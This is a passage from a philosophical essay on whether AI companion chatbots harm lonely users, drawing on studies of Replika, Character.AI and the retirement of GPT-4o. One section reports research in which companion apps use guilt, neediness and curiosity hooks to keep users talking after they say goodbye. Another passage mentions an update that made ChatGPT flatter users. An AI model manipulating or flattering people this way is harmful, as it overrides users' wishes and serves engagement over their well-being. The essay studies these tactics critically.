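The companion has helped every person who uses it, but users score more than a point lower than non-users. A survey that recorded only who had a companion and how each person was doing would make the companion look harmful.

Something like this may have happened on Character.AI. Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were a little more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and they reported much lower well-being. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for the size of people's social networks, the well-being gap for companionship use was only 0.22. That calculation left out how intensively people used their chatbots, so social networks may not explain the whole change. The well-being score also makes a gap likely, because three of its six questions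 were about loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she is lonely or lacks support will score low however much it helps her.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that chatbots make up for missing friends. If they did, companionship should look better for people with small networks than for people with large ones, but the researchers found no meaningful difference. This comparison has the same weakness, though, since isolated people who sought companionship may already have been worse off than those who did not. The year-long follow-up in *Living with AI Companions* is better suited to showing whether the companionship or the poor well-being came first.

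In Joan's case, the experiments are better evidence than the survey, and they suggest that the comfort is real but small and short-lived. A hedonist can accept that some people who use chatbots for companionship are harmed, perhaps because they see less of their friends, without having to say that Joan is harmed.

### A capacity that has nothing to work on

Suppose that Bea does make Joan's evenings less lonely and has no bad effects. The philosopher Grace Helton thinks something about the relationship may still be bad for Joan. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, Helton (2026) discusses what she calls pseudo-friendships, in which a person has the kind of emotional bond with a chatbot that people have with each other, and tries to use her capacity for friendship on it. Helton's argument can be set out in five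 steps.

1. The user tries to exercise her capacity for friendship, which includes at least the capacity to give and receive care for the other's own sake.
2. The chatbot cannot care about her for her own sake, and she cannot care about it for its own sake.
3. So her attempt must fail, and the chatbot thwarts her capacity for friendship.
4. The capacity for friendship is one of the centrally valuable human capacities.
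5. It is bad in itself for a person to be thwarted in exercising a centrally valuable capacity.

It follows that the pseudo-friendship is bad in itself for the user. The first step of the argument is partly a matter of definition. Helton leaves out people who use a chatbot to look up facts, practice a language, rehearse social skills or pass the time. A pseudo-friend need not believe that the chatbot cares about her. She may constantly feel that it does while knowing that it does not.

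To support the last step, Helton imagines that someone keeps blocking your way along a sidewalk. You can still walk elsewhere, and your ability to walk is undamaged, but she thinks the obstruction is bad in itself because it thwarts your control over your own body. She makes a similar point about a person who takes up a pseudo-science to understand the world. Its methods cannot produce knowledge, so the attempt will fail, and Helton thinks this is bad for the person even if they enjoy themselves and reason well about everything else.

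These examples are meant to apply even if the person does not mind. Helton holds that the capacity for friendship is valuable even in people who do not value it. Her premises therefore resemble a perfectionist's, and a hedonist will reject the last one. Blocking someone's path usually annoys them and makes them late, but a hedonist would not object if it did neither. Rice is not a hedonist, but he would also resist, because he denies that even unhealthy relationships are bad in themselves.

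Helton discusses an isolated person who keeps painful loneliness away through a pseudo-friendship. She allows that this benefit may be great enough to make the relationship valuable on the whole, and insists only that a full account must also include what is bad about it. On the comparative account of harm, she could therefore agree with a hedonist that Bea has not harmed Joan overall, though they would disagree about whether the pseudo-friendship was bad for Joan in one respect.

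Suppose that a long series of radio plays would spare Joan the same 2 units of displeasure an evening as Bea does, and that she would enjoy both equally. A hedonist would have no reason to prefer either for her sake. If Joan's relationship with Bea is a pseudo-friendship, Helton's argument implies that the radio would be better for her, other things equal, because listening to a play does not involve a failed attempt at friendship. Some people will agree, but others may feel that Bea is at least closer to what Joan needs.

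### The person who ties their own legs

The philosopher Luke Roelofs objected in the comments under Helton's post. If somebody blocks my way down the street, they stop me from doing what I am consciously trying to do. But suppose I tie my own legs together, perhaps because I am an artist or a comedian. My efforts to walk fail because I wanted them to, which seems odd but unobjectionable. Roelofs thinks the same is true of someone who knows that a chatbot cannot be her friend and chooses to treat it like one to feel less lonely, because she gets what she set out to get.

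Part of this objection is easy to answer. Roelofs calls blocking a capacity wrong, whereas Helton calls it bad for the person. Consent can remove the wrong without removing what is bad for the person. A nun who takes a vow of silence wrongs nobody, but we may still think she has given up something good. Helton could say the comedian has done the same on a very small scale, and that the laughs make up for it.

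That answer does not help Helton much with Joan, who gave up nothing when she switched Bea on. Without Bea, Joan would use her capacity for friendship no more than she does now, apart from the telephone call on Sundays. Helton has to say that trying and failing is bad in a way that having no opportunity is not, and then it matters a good deal what Joan is trying to do.

If Joan only wants a pleasant hour, she is like the person relieving boredom, and Helton's argument does not apply to her. Helton does mean to include her if her feelings respond to Bea as if it cared, even though she knows it does not and has no wish to be fooled. But in that case Joan has deliberately arranged this response for the comfort it brings. She therefore seems comparable to the comedian, who is not failing at anything he set out to do even though his legs strain against the rope.

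Or perhaps Joan still hopes, despite what she knows, that Bea will turn out to be a friend. In that case she is failing at something that matters to her, and Helton's argument is most convincing. But a desire theorist can also call this bad for her, because one of her desires is unfulfilled, and a hedonist would expect the hope to end in disappointment. So Helton's argument works best for users who also lose something according to other theories. A clear-eyed user who gets the comfort she wanted can reply, with good reason, that she did it on purpose.

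Roelofs does think that chatbots may degrade people's capacity for friendship, but suggests that we should understand this as a loss of skill. A hedonist can accept this, since someone who has lost that skill will probably miss out on a lot of pleasure. But it gives little reason to worry about Joan unless new people come into her life. If they do, talking to the chatbot for an hour every evening might have kept her in practice, or it might have accustomed her to a companion that never needs anything from her.

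### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

Helton's argument fails at an earlier point if chatbots can be friends. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) argue that some already are. On their account, friendship requires only that each party has positive intentions toward the other and that their interactions are mostly rewarding. Feelings of love or concern are usually a sign of positive intentions but are not required.

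Weijers and Munn support this with an example of two friends, Shelly and Sam, who both want the best for Charlie. Shelly feels everything strongly, and when Charlie is bereaved she is too upset to help. Sam feels less and turns up to help. If Sam is at least as good a friend, strength of feeling cannot be what makes someone a good friend. They also discuss people with depersonalization disorder, who may be unable to feel love for their families while knowing that they value them. It would be harsh to say that such people cannot be anyone's friend.

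These cases show that friendship does not require strong feelings. It is less clear that they show a chatbot can be a friend, because Sam and the person with the disorder both want somebody else's life to go well. Weijers and Munn reply that developers can make a user's good one of an AI system's goals, and that this goal plays the same role as a human friend's wishes. They don't think it matters that the goal comes from a programmer, since people's own preferences come from genes and upbringing.

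Even if we accept this, whether Bea is a friend to Joan by Weijers and Munn's standard may depend on the goals the company trained it to have. Weijers and Munn exclude the con artist who spends months being charming in order to rob his victim, because he does not wish her well. Developers who train a companion to keep people subscribing, or to win their approval, have given it a goal that may conflict with those people's good, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

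The other requirement, that the person enjoys the interaction, is also hard to check. Kirk and colleagues found that some people come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, assume that people who keep paying for a chatbot probably find it rewarding, which is reasonable in many cases but may not hold for these people.

Munn and Weijers conclude that there is no good objection in principle to friendships between people and AI, though there may be practical worries if they become widespread. One of their examples, which is close to Joan's case, is a housebound person. The internet has given her more chances to make friends, but she may still have to explain awkwardly to each new acquaintance why she cannot come out. This would not be a problem with an AI friend. Munn and Weijers also suggest that a chatbot could help people who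 are shy, or whom others have treated badly, gain the confidence to approach other people.

### Whether anyone can be a friend to a chatbot

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree with the usual criticism that software cannot love us, but their main argument is that Joan cannot be a friend to Bea, her chatbot. A friend cares about your good for your own sake, which makes sense only if you have a good of your own, and they think Bea has none.

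They explain the idea by comparing a camel with a car. Things can be good or bad for both: cyanide is bad for a camel, and sand in the fuel line is bad for a car. But whether a car is in good condition depends on what people want cars for, whereas a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life. We can use a camel for transport, but we don't need to mention transport to explain what its heart is for. A chatbot is like the car in this respect, so it has no good that matters apart from ours.

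One might object that Joan is fond of the character Bea, not the program that produces it. Lott and Hasselberger reply that the character is also a tool, made to be whatever its users need. They imagine a product called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practice responding with compassion. A virus that made Lamentbot cheerful would break the product, even though the character would be happier.

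Weijers and Munn point out that people value rivers and ecosystems for their own sake, and they think that someone who has lovingly restored a car and sold it may want the new owner to look after it for the car's sake. But Lott and Hasselberger find such a wish barely intelligible. They say a car lover may admire the design or the history, but if he denies any interest in those and insists he is thinking only of the car, we start to wonder whether he believes it is alive. Lott and Hasselberger seem right about the car, because although the feeling is common, it is hard to say what the car would gain from being looked after.

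Lott and Hasselberger's argument also raises a problem for Helton. They hold that caring about something for its own sake involves taking it to have a good of its own, just as being afraid of a water bottle involves finding it somehow dangerous. If Joan fully understands what Bea is, whatever she feels toward it cannot be the care that friendship requires. It is then doubtful that she is attempting friendship, and if she isn't, Bea cannot thwart her attempt. Helton can answer that people's feelings often don't match what they know. Joan's attitude toward Bea would then fall somewhere between a friend's and a radio listener's, which may be accurate.

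Lott and Hasselberger say that Joan misses the pleasure of seeing a friend do well and of having helped. They say she also misses the moral growth that comes from having to be patient, forgiving or brave for someone else. Both are real losses compared with having a human friend, and a hedonist can count the missing pleasure, but Joan would miss both equally if she watched television instead of talking to the chatbot.

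Lott and Hasselberger go further and call the idea of a technological solution to loneliness confused, because only friendship solves loneliness and no tool can be a friend. But they conflate the lack of friends with the unpleasant feeling it causes. A tool cannot supply friends, but the experiments suggest that it can relieve the feeling, and it is not confused to want that. They accept that some people may benefit, but they also have a more practical worry that a companion designed to be always there for you trains you to think relationships are about yourself. This could harm people who have other relationships by damaging those relationships, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results on flattery and social satisfaction suggest.

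### Is it paternalistic to call a comfort bad?

Joan may find it impertinent for philosophers to debate whether Bea is bad for her. She knows that Bea is a chatbot and she likes it, so she may think that the question is hers to answer.

Paternalism is usually understood as interfering with a person's choices, against her wishes, for her own good. Saying that something is bad for her doesn't interfere with her choices, just as a doctor who tells a patient that smoking is bad for him hasn't taken away his cigarettes. Anyone who wanted to justify taking Bea away would have to show that it is bad for Joan on the whole and that she would be better off without it. Even then, she may be entitled to make her own mistakes. Helton's argument doesn't establish that Bea is bad for Joan on the whole. Lott and Hasselberger say explicitly that they are not criticizing people who value their companions.

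Hedonists are open to the charge too, because they will also sometimes tell a person that what she has chosen is bad for her, as they would tell Ruth after forty evenings. But hedonism does not require them to interfere. Mill, who thought that only pleasure was good for people, also argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him.

Munn and Weijers connect the two questions more closely. They argue that nobody has a moral responsibility to discourage friendships with AI, partly because it is far from clear that they are harmful. In their earlier paper, they said chatbots might need regulating like dangerous activities or unhealthy substances if relationships with them were much inferior to human friendship and took time away from it. But one can think Bea is a poor substitute for a friend and still think nobody should discourage Joan from using it.

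Even if we don't interfere, it seems disrespectful to tell a well-informed adult that something is bad for her when she has considered it and disagrees. This is an objection to theories on which things can be bad for people regardless of their attitudes, and many desire theorists share it. Joan would like a human friend, but that desire goes unfulfilled whether or not she talks to Bea. Given the choices she has, she wants to talk to Bea, and knowing more about how chatbots work would not change her mind. An informed-desire theorist should therefore agree with the hedonist that talking to Bea is good for her.

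The critic can reply that people who have gone without something for years often stop wanting it. If Joan told her niece that she no longer missed having friends, the niece might reasonably feel sorry for her and not simply take her at her word. But the niece's sympathy would be for Joan's isolation, and it would not follow that Bea had made things worse.

Consent is less useful when the user does not understand what she is talking to. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, however often she repeated herself, and he thinks this would add a great deal of happiness to the world. He also grants that she would lose the intrinsic value of dealing with a real person. Somebody else has to decide for her. A hedonist would consider only how she feels,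 now and later. A desire theorist might consider what she would have wanted while she was well, and she might have hated the idea of a chatbot friend.

We can also criticize the choices of the people who supply a companion without telling Joan how to spend her evenings. If her niece stops phoning because Bea is there, Joan loses her only human conversation of the week. A hedonist can count that as a harm even if Joan never complains, since she would have enjoyed the calls. The niece could instead look for more company for her aunt. De Freitas and colleagues cite a program in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week, for about ten minutes each time, and loneliness fell over four weeks. Joan could accept such calls and keep Bea for the other evenings.

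## Dependency on a companion that can be changed or withdrawn

Joan's evenings with Bea depend on a company that can change how Bea talks, raise the price or close the service without asking her. A user is emotionally dependent on an AI system when they rely on it for comfort that they find hard to do without. Two companies have already changed or withdrawn chatbots that people relied on in this way, and some of those people grieved. If the conversations were pleasant and the grief came only when they stopped, it is unclear whether a hedonist should attribute the harm to the chatbot or to its withdrawal.

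### Replika in 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind Replika, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their chatbots, which now replied to their advances with "let's change the subject". People wrote that they were heartbroken or in crisis, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let anyone who had joined before February restore the old version.

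*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. But they call this part of their work correlational. The mental health count comes from a search for phrases such as "I feel alone", and it measures posts rather than people, so distressed users may simply have posted more.

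In an experiment, the same team asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that an update had made their companion cold toward them. They rated the mourning they expected at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 if the update changed nothing. If the company offered to restore the old version, the rating for the cold companion was 39. In another experiment, participants imagined an update that let their companion talk to thousands more people at once and be in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that this was a technical improvement but still expected to mourn more than people whose companion stayed the same (40 against 14). These figures are predictions about an imagined loss, and people might feel differently after a real one.

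### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

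A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared GPT-4o to a friend and "cried all morning" when it was withdrawn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that other users called its successors cold, robotic and soulless. Shortly before the model's final retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate it themselves.

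Many of the protesters objected for reasons other than grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the August protest and found attachment to the model in 402 (27%). Other users complained that OpenAI had disrupted their work or taken away their choice. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found a similar mix of reasons. These studies analyzed public posts and did not measure users' mental health, so the GPT-4o protests are limited evidence of how much anyone suffered.

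OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It said that by January only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The service has hundreds of millions of users, so this is still a large number of people, probably including those most attached to the model.

### Which event did the harm

Dennis, another invented user, is a baker who finishes work at ten in the morning, when everyone he knows is busy. He spends an hour talking to a companion AI called Pip and then goes to bed. Without Pip, that hour would be worth 1 unit of pleasure to him, and with Pip it is worth 3. One day the company closes the service. Dennis misses Pip badly for 60 days, and over those days he is 300 units worse off than if he had never heard of it. So:

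*effect of starting with Pip = (2 × days of use) − 300*

The comparative account lets us assess the start and the withdrawal separately.

| Event | Compared with | After 100 days of use | After 300 days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis starts talking to Pip | Never starting | 100 units worse off | 300 units better off |
| The company withdraws Pip | Keeping Pip for those 60 days | 420 units worse off | 420 units worse off |

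The withdrawal harms Dennis in either case, because he suffers the grief and misses 60 pleasant hours. Whether starting harmed him depends on how long he had Pip. If the withdrawal comes after 100 days, both events harm him, but we cannot add the two harms together, because both rows include the same 300 units of grief, which he would have avoided if either event had not happened.

These sums assume that grief is the same however long the attachment lasted, but longer attachments may well cause more grief. De Freitas and colleagues found that imagining a change to their companion upset paying subscribers more than free users. If every day with Pip added 3 units to Dennis's eventual grief, each day would leave him 1 unit worse off overall.

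A hedonist can therefore say that using a companion is pleasant but creates a risk of grief. If the company never closes the service, that risk does Dennis no harm unless he worries about it. Some users do worry. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. One woman said that for a time she had "trembled" at the thought of losing her partner to the platform's rules. Her fear was unpleasant whether or not the loss ever came.

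Withdrawing a companion can also benefit its user in the end. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was making some users' lives less pleasant in the long run, for instance with flattery that led to quarrels, losing it may have left them better off overall despite a bad month, but nobody has followed those users to find out.

### Would a permanent service solve the problem?

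If the grief comes from withdrawal, a company could prevent it by promising never to withdraw the companion. Many people will think that this misses what is wrong with dependence, just as a more reliable dealer would not solve an addict's problem.

As an account of grief, this answer is more plausible than it sounds. When a widow grieves, most of us would say that the death harmed her and that the marriage was good while it lasted. If grief showed that the relationship itself was harmful, every close relationship that ends in a death would be harmful. A critic who thinks Dennis's attachment was bad for him all along needs a reason that does not apply equally to the widow.

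In practice, no company can guarantee that a companion will remain available and unchanged. Regulators intervene, firms fail, and even a model as popular as GPT-4o lasted only 641 days in ChatGPT. Restoring an old version has limited benefit. In the experiment with the imagined cold companion, people who could go back to the old version still expected to mourn more than twice as much as people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed.

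Making the companion permanent would also not prevent any harm that dependence does while the companion is still available. Dennis might be missing better company, or he might come to want Pip more while enjoying it less, as some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did with their chatbot. A hedonist can count both as harms, and a permanent service would prolong them. So she should propose permanence only as a way to prevent grief, and ask separately whether dependence makes people's lives less pleasant while it lasts.

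### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

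Their first report, in March 2025, suggested that the voice versions had some early advantages. A revised analysis found no significant effect of anything the researchers had assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever version they had. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so the loneliness may have come first, as in the survey of Character.AI users. Like Kirk and colleagues' trial, this one had no group without a chatbot.

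Later studies have tested parts of this with different designs, and their results conflict. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group without AI, assigning people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

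*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a much larger experiment that suggests the opposite. CESifo, a research network in Munich, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Loneliness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month observational study in four English-speaking countries in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and this use in turn predicted more loneliness.

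If the French result holds up, hedonists can count the added loneliness directly as a harm. The Replika trial suggests that people can use a companion every day for three weeks without becoming lonelier. None of these studies lasted long enough to measure the effects on someone like Dennis after years with the same companion.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

A company that earns money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases has a reason to keep Dennis talking when he would rather go to bed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included a farewell, and long conversations were more likely to include one.

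The researchers tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges of small talk, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Five of the apps replied with some form of emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of conversations, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that is run by a public benefit corporation, never did, which brings the average for all six to about 31%.

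To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the apps, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed after the goodbye | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
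| Plain farewell | A wish for a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Saying it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
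| Claiming to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic that the researchers tested kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell did. Hinting that the user would miss something worked through curiosity, and the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of people replied politely, as if they did not want to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

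A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hint with a plain farewell. After a 15-minute conversation, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment of continuing was 57 with the hint and 58 without it. People rated how they felt just after the reply, so the ratings don't show how pleasant the extra minute turned out to be. People who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment, so the two are hard to separate completely. But there is no sign that the tactic kept people talking by offering them more enjoyment.

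The hint was also the least likely to put people off. In another study, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The rating was 43 out of 100 for the hint, about the same as for a neutral farewell, and 74 for pretending to hold the user back. A company that wanted an effective tactic that wouldn't lose customers would probably choose the hint.

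If it worked on Dennis every morning as it did in the experiment, he would lose about eight hours of sleep a year. That is a small harm, but hedonists can easily recognize it, because the extra time brings him no more pleasure and leaves him a little more tired. Time spent in an app measures engagement rather than pleasure, since people can stay out of curiosity, anger or politeness.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. A hedonist can accept this and condemn the result if the loneliness does continue. Designs that hold people's attention without pleasing them are therefore not counterexamples to hedonism about harm. A critic needs a case in which a user depends on a companion and enjoys it as much as he would enjoy anything else he could do.

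### A user who is glad to be dependent

Suppose Dennis is such a user. He knows he would find it hard to do without Pip, and he likes this because it gives him something to look forward to at the end of a shift. Two ideas about desires might explain why his dependence is still bad for him.

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated the idea with two addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict wishes he did not want it, while the willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but desire theorists can use the distinction to say which desires matter for well-being. If a woman opens a companion app every night and wishes she did not want to, each conversation satisfies a desire she would rather not have and frustrates her desire to be free of it. That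 could be bad for her even if she enjoys the conversations.

This doesn't work for Dennis, who is like the willing addict. He wants Pip and is glad that he does, so he has no conflict that would count against the companion on this theory. Pip may have taught him to approve of his attachment, perhaps by telling him every morning how special their bond is. But adding a further desire, about whether he wants to approve of it, doesn't help, because Pip could have shaped that desire too.

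The test can also indicate harm where there may be none. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people close to an AI companion often face shame and stigma. Someone might wish she did not want her companion, but only because her colleagues would laugh at her. A hedonist can count her shame as a harm because it is unpleasant, but the fault seems to lie with her colleagues.

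An adaptive preference is one that someone forms because their options are poor. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Muldoon and Parke argue that companion apps are filling a gap left by shrinking mental health services and community life, which suggests that some users want companions because they have learned to expect little else. Dennis may be one of them. He gradually lost his friends because of his working hours, and he now says that people are tiring and that he prefers Pip. If he would not have formed this preference with a daytime job, satisfying it is poor evidence that his life is going well.

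But, as with Joan's isolation, this does not show that the chatbot made things worse. Under this idea, the fault lies with Dennis's working hours, and Pip is at fault only if it helped to narrow his options, for example by making him comfortable enough to stop looking for other work. If Dennis had several friends asking him to breakfast and still preferred Pip, nothing would be wrong under this idea.

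The appeal to adaptive preferences also depends on another theory. A man who loses his hearing may give up concerts and come to love gardening, and few people would call that a harm, although his preference came from a loss of options. To distinguish his case from that of the fox and the sour grapes, we have to decide whether his new life is a good one. A list theorist will say that friendship is worth more than a chatbot, but that judgment rests on the list rather than on how the preference formed.

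| User | Second-order desires | Adaptive preferences | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes that she did not want the companion | A harm, because her desires conflict | Depends on how she came to want it | Counts the distress of the conflict |
| Glad to be dependent, with few alternatives | No harm | A suspect preference, but perhaps not the companion's fault | A harm only if an available alternative would have been more pleasant |
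| Glad to be dependent, with good alternatives | No harm | No harm | A harm only if one of the alternatives would have been more pleasant |

Critics often raise adaptive preferences as an objection to hedonism too, since people who get used to very little can come to feel content with it. A hedonist must count that contentment as good for them, but she need not believe Dennis when he says he would enjoy breakfast with his friends less. He may be wrong, since he has not tried it for years.

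### Spouses and insulin

A person with diabetes may depend on insulin to stay alive, and a man may depend on his wife for most of his happiness. We do not normally think this dependence makes either of them worse off. Dependence itself therefore does not seem to be the problem, and critics of companion AI need to say what makes Dennis's dependence unhealthy.

Spouses change and die too, but Leuenberger suggests that marriage differs because both people in a working relationship are invested in it. Neither Pip nor the company that owns it is attached to Dennis. This matters to a hedonist because a wife who cares about her husband will think about how he would feel if she left, while a company may look mainly at how many people still use the product. But a company that makes insulin isn't attached to its customers either, and it doesn't follow that their dependence is unhealthy. An objective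 list theorist can reply that mutual care is part of what makes marriage good in itself. That explains why Pip is worth less than a wife, but it doesn't show that Pip harms Dennis.

Stopping a drug can harm a patient in two ways. When a patient stops taking insulin, the danger comes from the disease that the insulin was controlling. Some other drugs cause new symptoms when a person stops taking them, such as rebound headaches after too many painkillers. Dennis's loss includes both kinds of harm. His mornings fall from 3 units back to 1 because he no longer has Pip's help, and then fall below 1 for 60 days. Only the fall below 1 results from his dependence. A study that compares users just before and just after a companion is withdrawn will not separate the two effects.

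Insulin is also easier to replace, since another manufacturer's product can usually do the same job, but users who lose a particular companion often reject its successor. A companion might also make other pleasures harder to enjoy, which insulin doesn't do. A hedonist can call dependence unhealthy when it takes away more pleasure than it brings, counting the risk of loss and the effect on the rest of the person's life. By that standard, dependence is unhealthy in some marriages and may be fine with some companions. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users that found patterns of dependence like those in dysfunctional human relationships. Pang and colleagues found good, neutral and bad effects among the 30 people they interviewed, and concluded that the AI tended to intensify whatever emotional state a person was already in.

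Doctors often reduce the dose of a drug gradually when stopping suddenly would cause suffering. A company could retire a companion in a similar way, by giving users long notice and letting them keep the old version for a while. In August 2025, users complained that GPT-4o had disappeared without warning. When OpenAI later retired it for good, it gave them about two weeks' notice.

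## The imagined user who stays contented for life

Nobody has studied a chatbot user from her first conversation to her death, so a critic who wants a clear test of hedonism has to invent such a user. Celia is 25 when she moves to a small seaside town to work as a surveyor. In the evenings she writes songs and sings them to a companion AI called Theo, which tells her every one is a marvel. Theo also keeps her company and takes her side after arguments at work. She knows it is software and does not love her, but she believes its praise of her songs, which are dull. Without Theo, she would have joined the town's folk club. Two of its members would have become her closest friends and told her which songs were dull until she wrote better ones.

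The company never changes or withdraws Theo, and Celia never tires of it or learns the truth about her songs. She gets on well with her colleagues and neighbors but has no close friends and does not miss having any. She dies at 85, pleased with her life. She would have had more pleasure at the folk club, but also stage fright, frank criticism, a long quarrel and the death of a friend.

| Average units a day | Life with Theo | Life with the folk club |
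|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 11 | 13 |
| Displeasure | 1 | 3 |
| Hedonic balance | 10 | 10 |

Sixty years is about 21,900 days, so each life has a hedonic balance of 219,000. The test is fair because Celia's lifetime balance is no lower than it would have been under the relevant alternative. Ruth missed better evenings, Nora missed lunches with her sister and Dennis grieved for Pip, but Celia has no such shortfall. Hedonism and the comparative account together imply that Theo did not harm her. Anyone who thinks the folk club would have been better for her has a reason to reject hedonism.

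Celia is also the least realistic of these users. She enjoys her chatbot for sixty years, whereas the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial enjoyed a friendly chatbot less as the month went on. The hedonist still has to judge her case, since a theory of what well-being consists in should apply to unlikely lives too. But the fact that her life is so unlikely is a reason to be careful about how we react to her.

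### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

Philosophers have used similar cases against hedonism for decades. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Every two years they would come out to choose their experiences for the next two. In his 1989 version, people choose whether to enter for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy look after the machines. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it, and do not want to live only in a man-made reality.

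People may want things that do them no good, so a refusal does not prove that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. If most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good in itself.

Thomas Nagel introduced the example of the businessman who is happy only because his family and colleagues deceive him. Kagan adapted it to compare two lives that feel exactly alike. In one, the man's family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and in the other, they all pretend to for their own gain.

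| | Experience machine | Deceived businessman | Celia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the real world | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knows where the pleasure comes from | No | No | Partly: she knows what Theo is, but not that its praise is undeserved |
| Pleasure compared with the other life | Greater | The same | The same overall |
| Feels the same as the other life | No | Yes | No |

Celia surveys real houses and talks to real neighbors, and her only large mistake is about her songs. Many readers will therefore find her life less disturbing than the other two, but her case is also harder to dismiss as science fiction. Vlad, in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, redesigns the machine so that users enter for an hour or two, remember their real lives and can leave when they like. Vlad thinks that far more people would accept this version, and that companion apps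 such as Replika already fit it well. Users of this machine might gradually neglect their families while telling themselves that they could always go back. Celia similarly chooses Theo one evening at a time, on some 21,900 evenings, without ever deciding to spend her life with it.

### What people choose when the machine is already home

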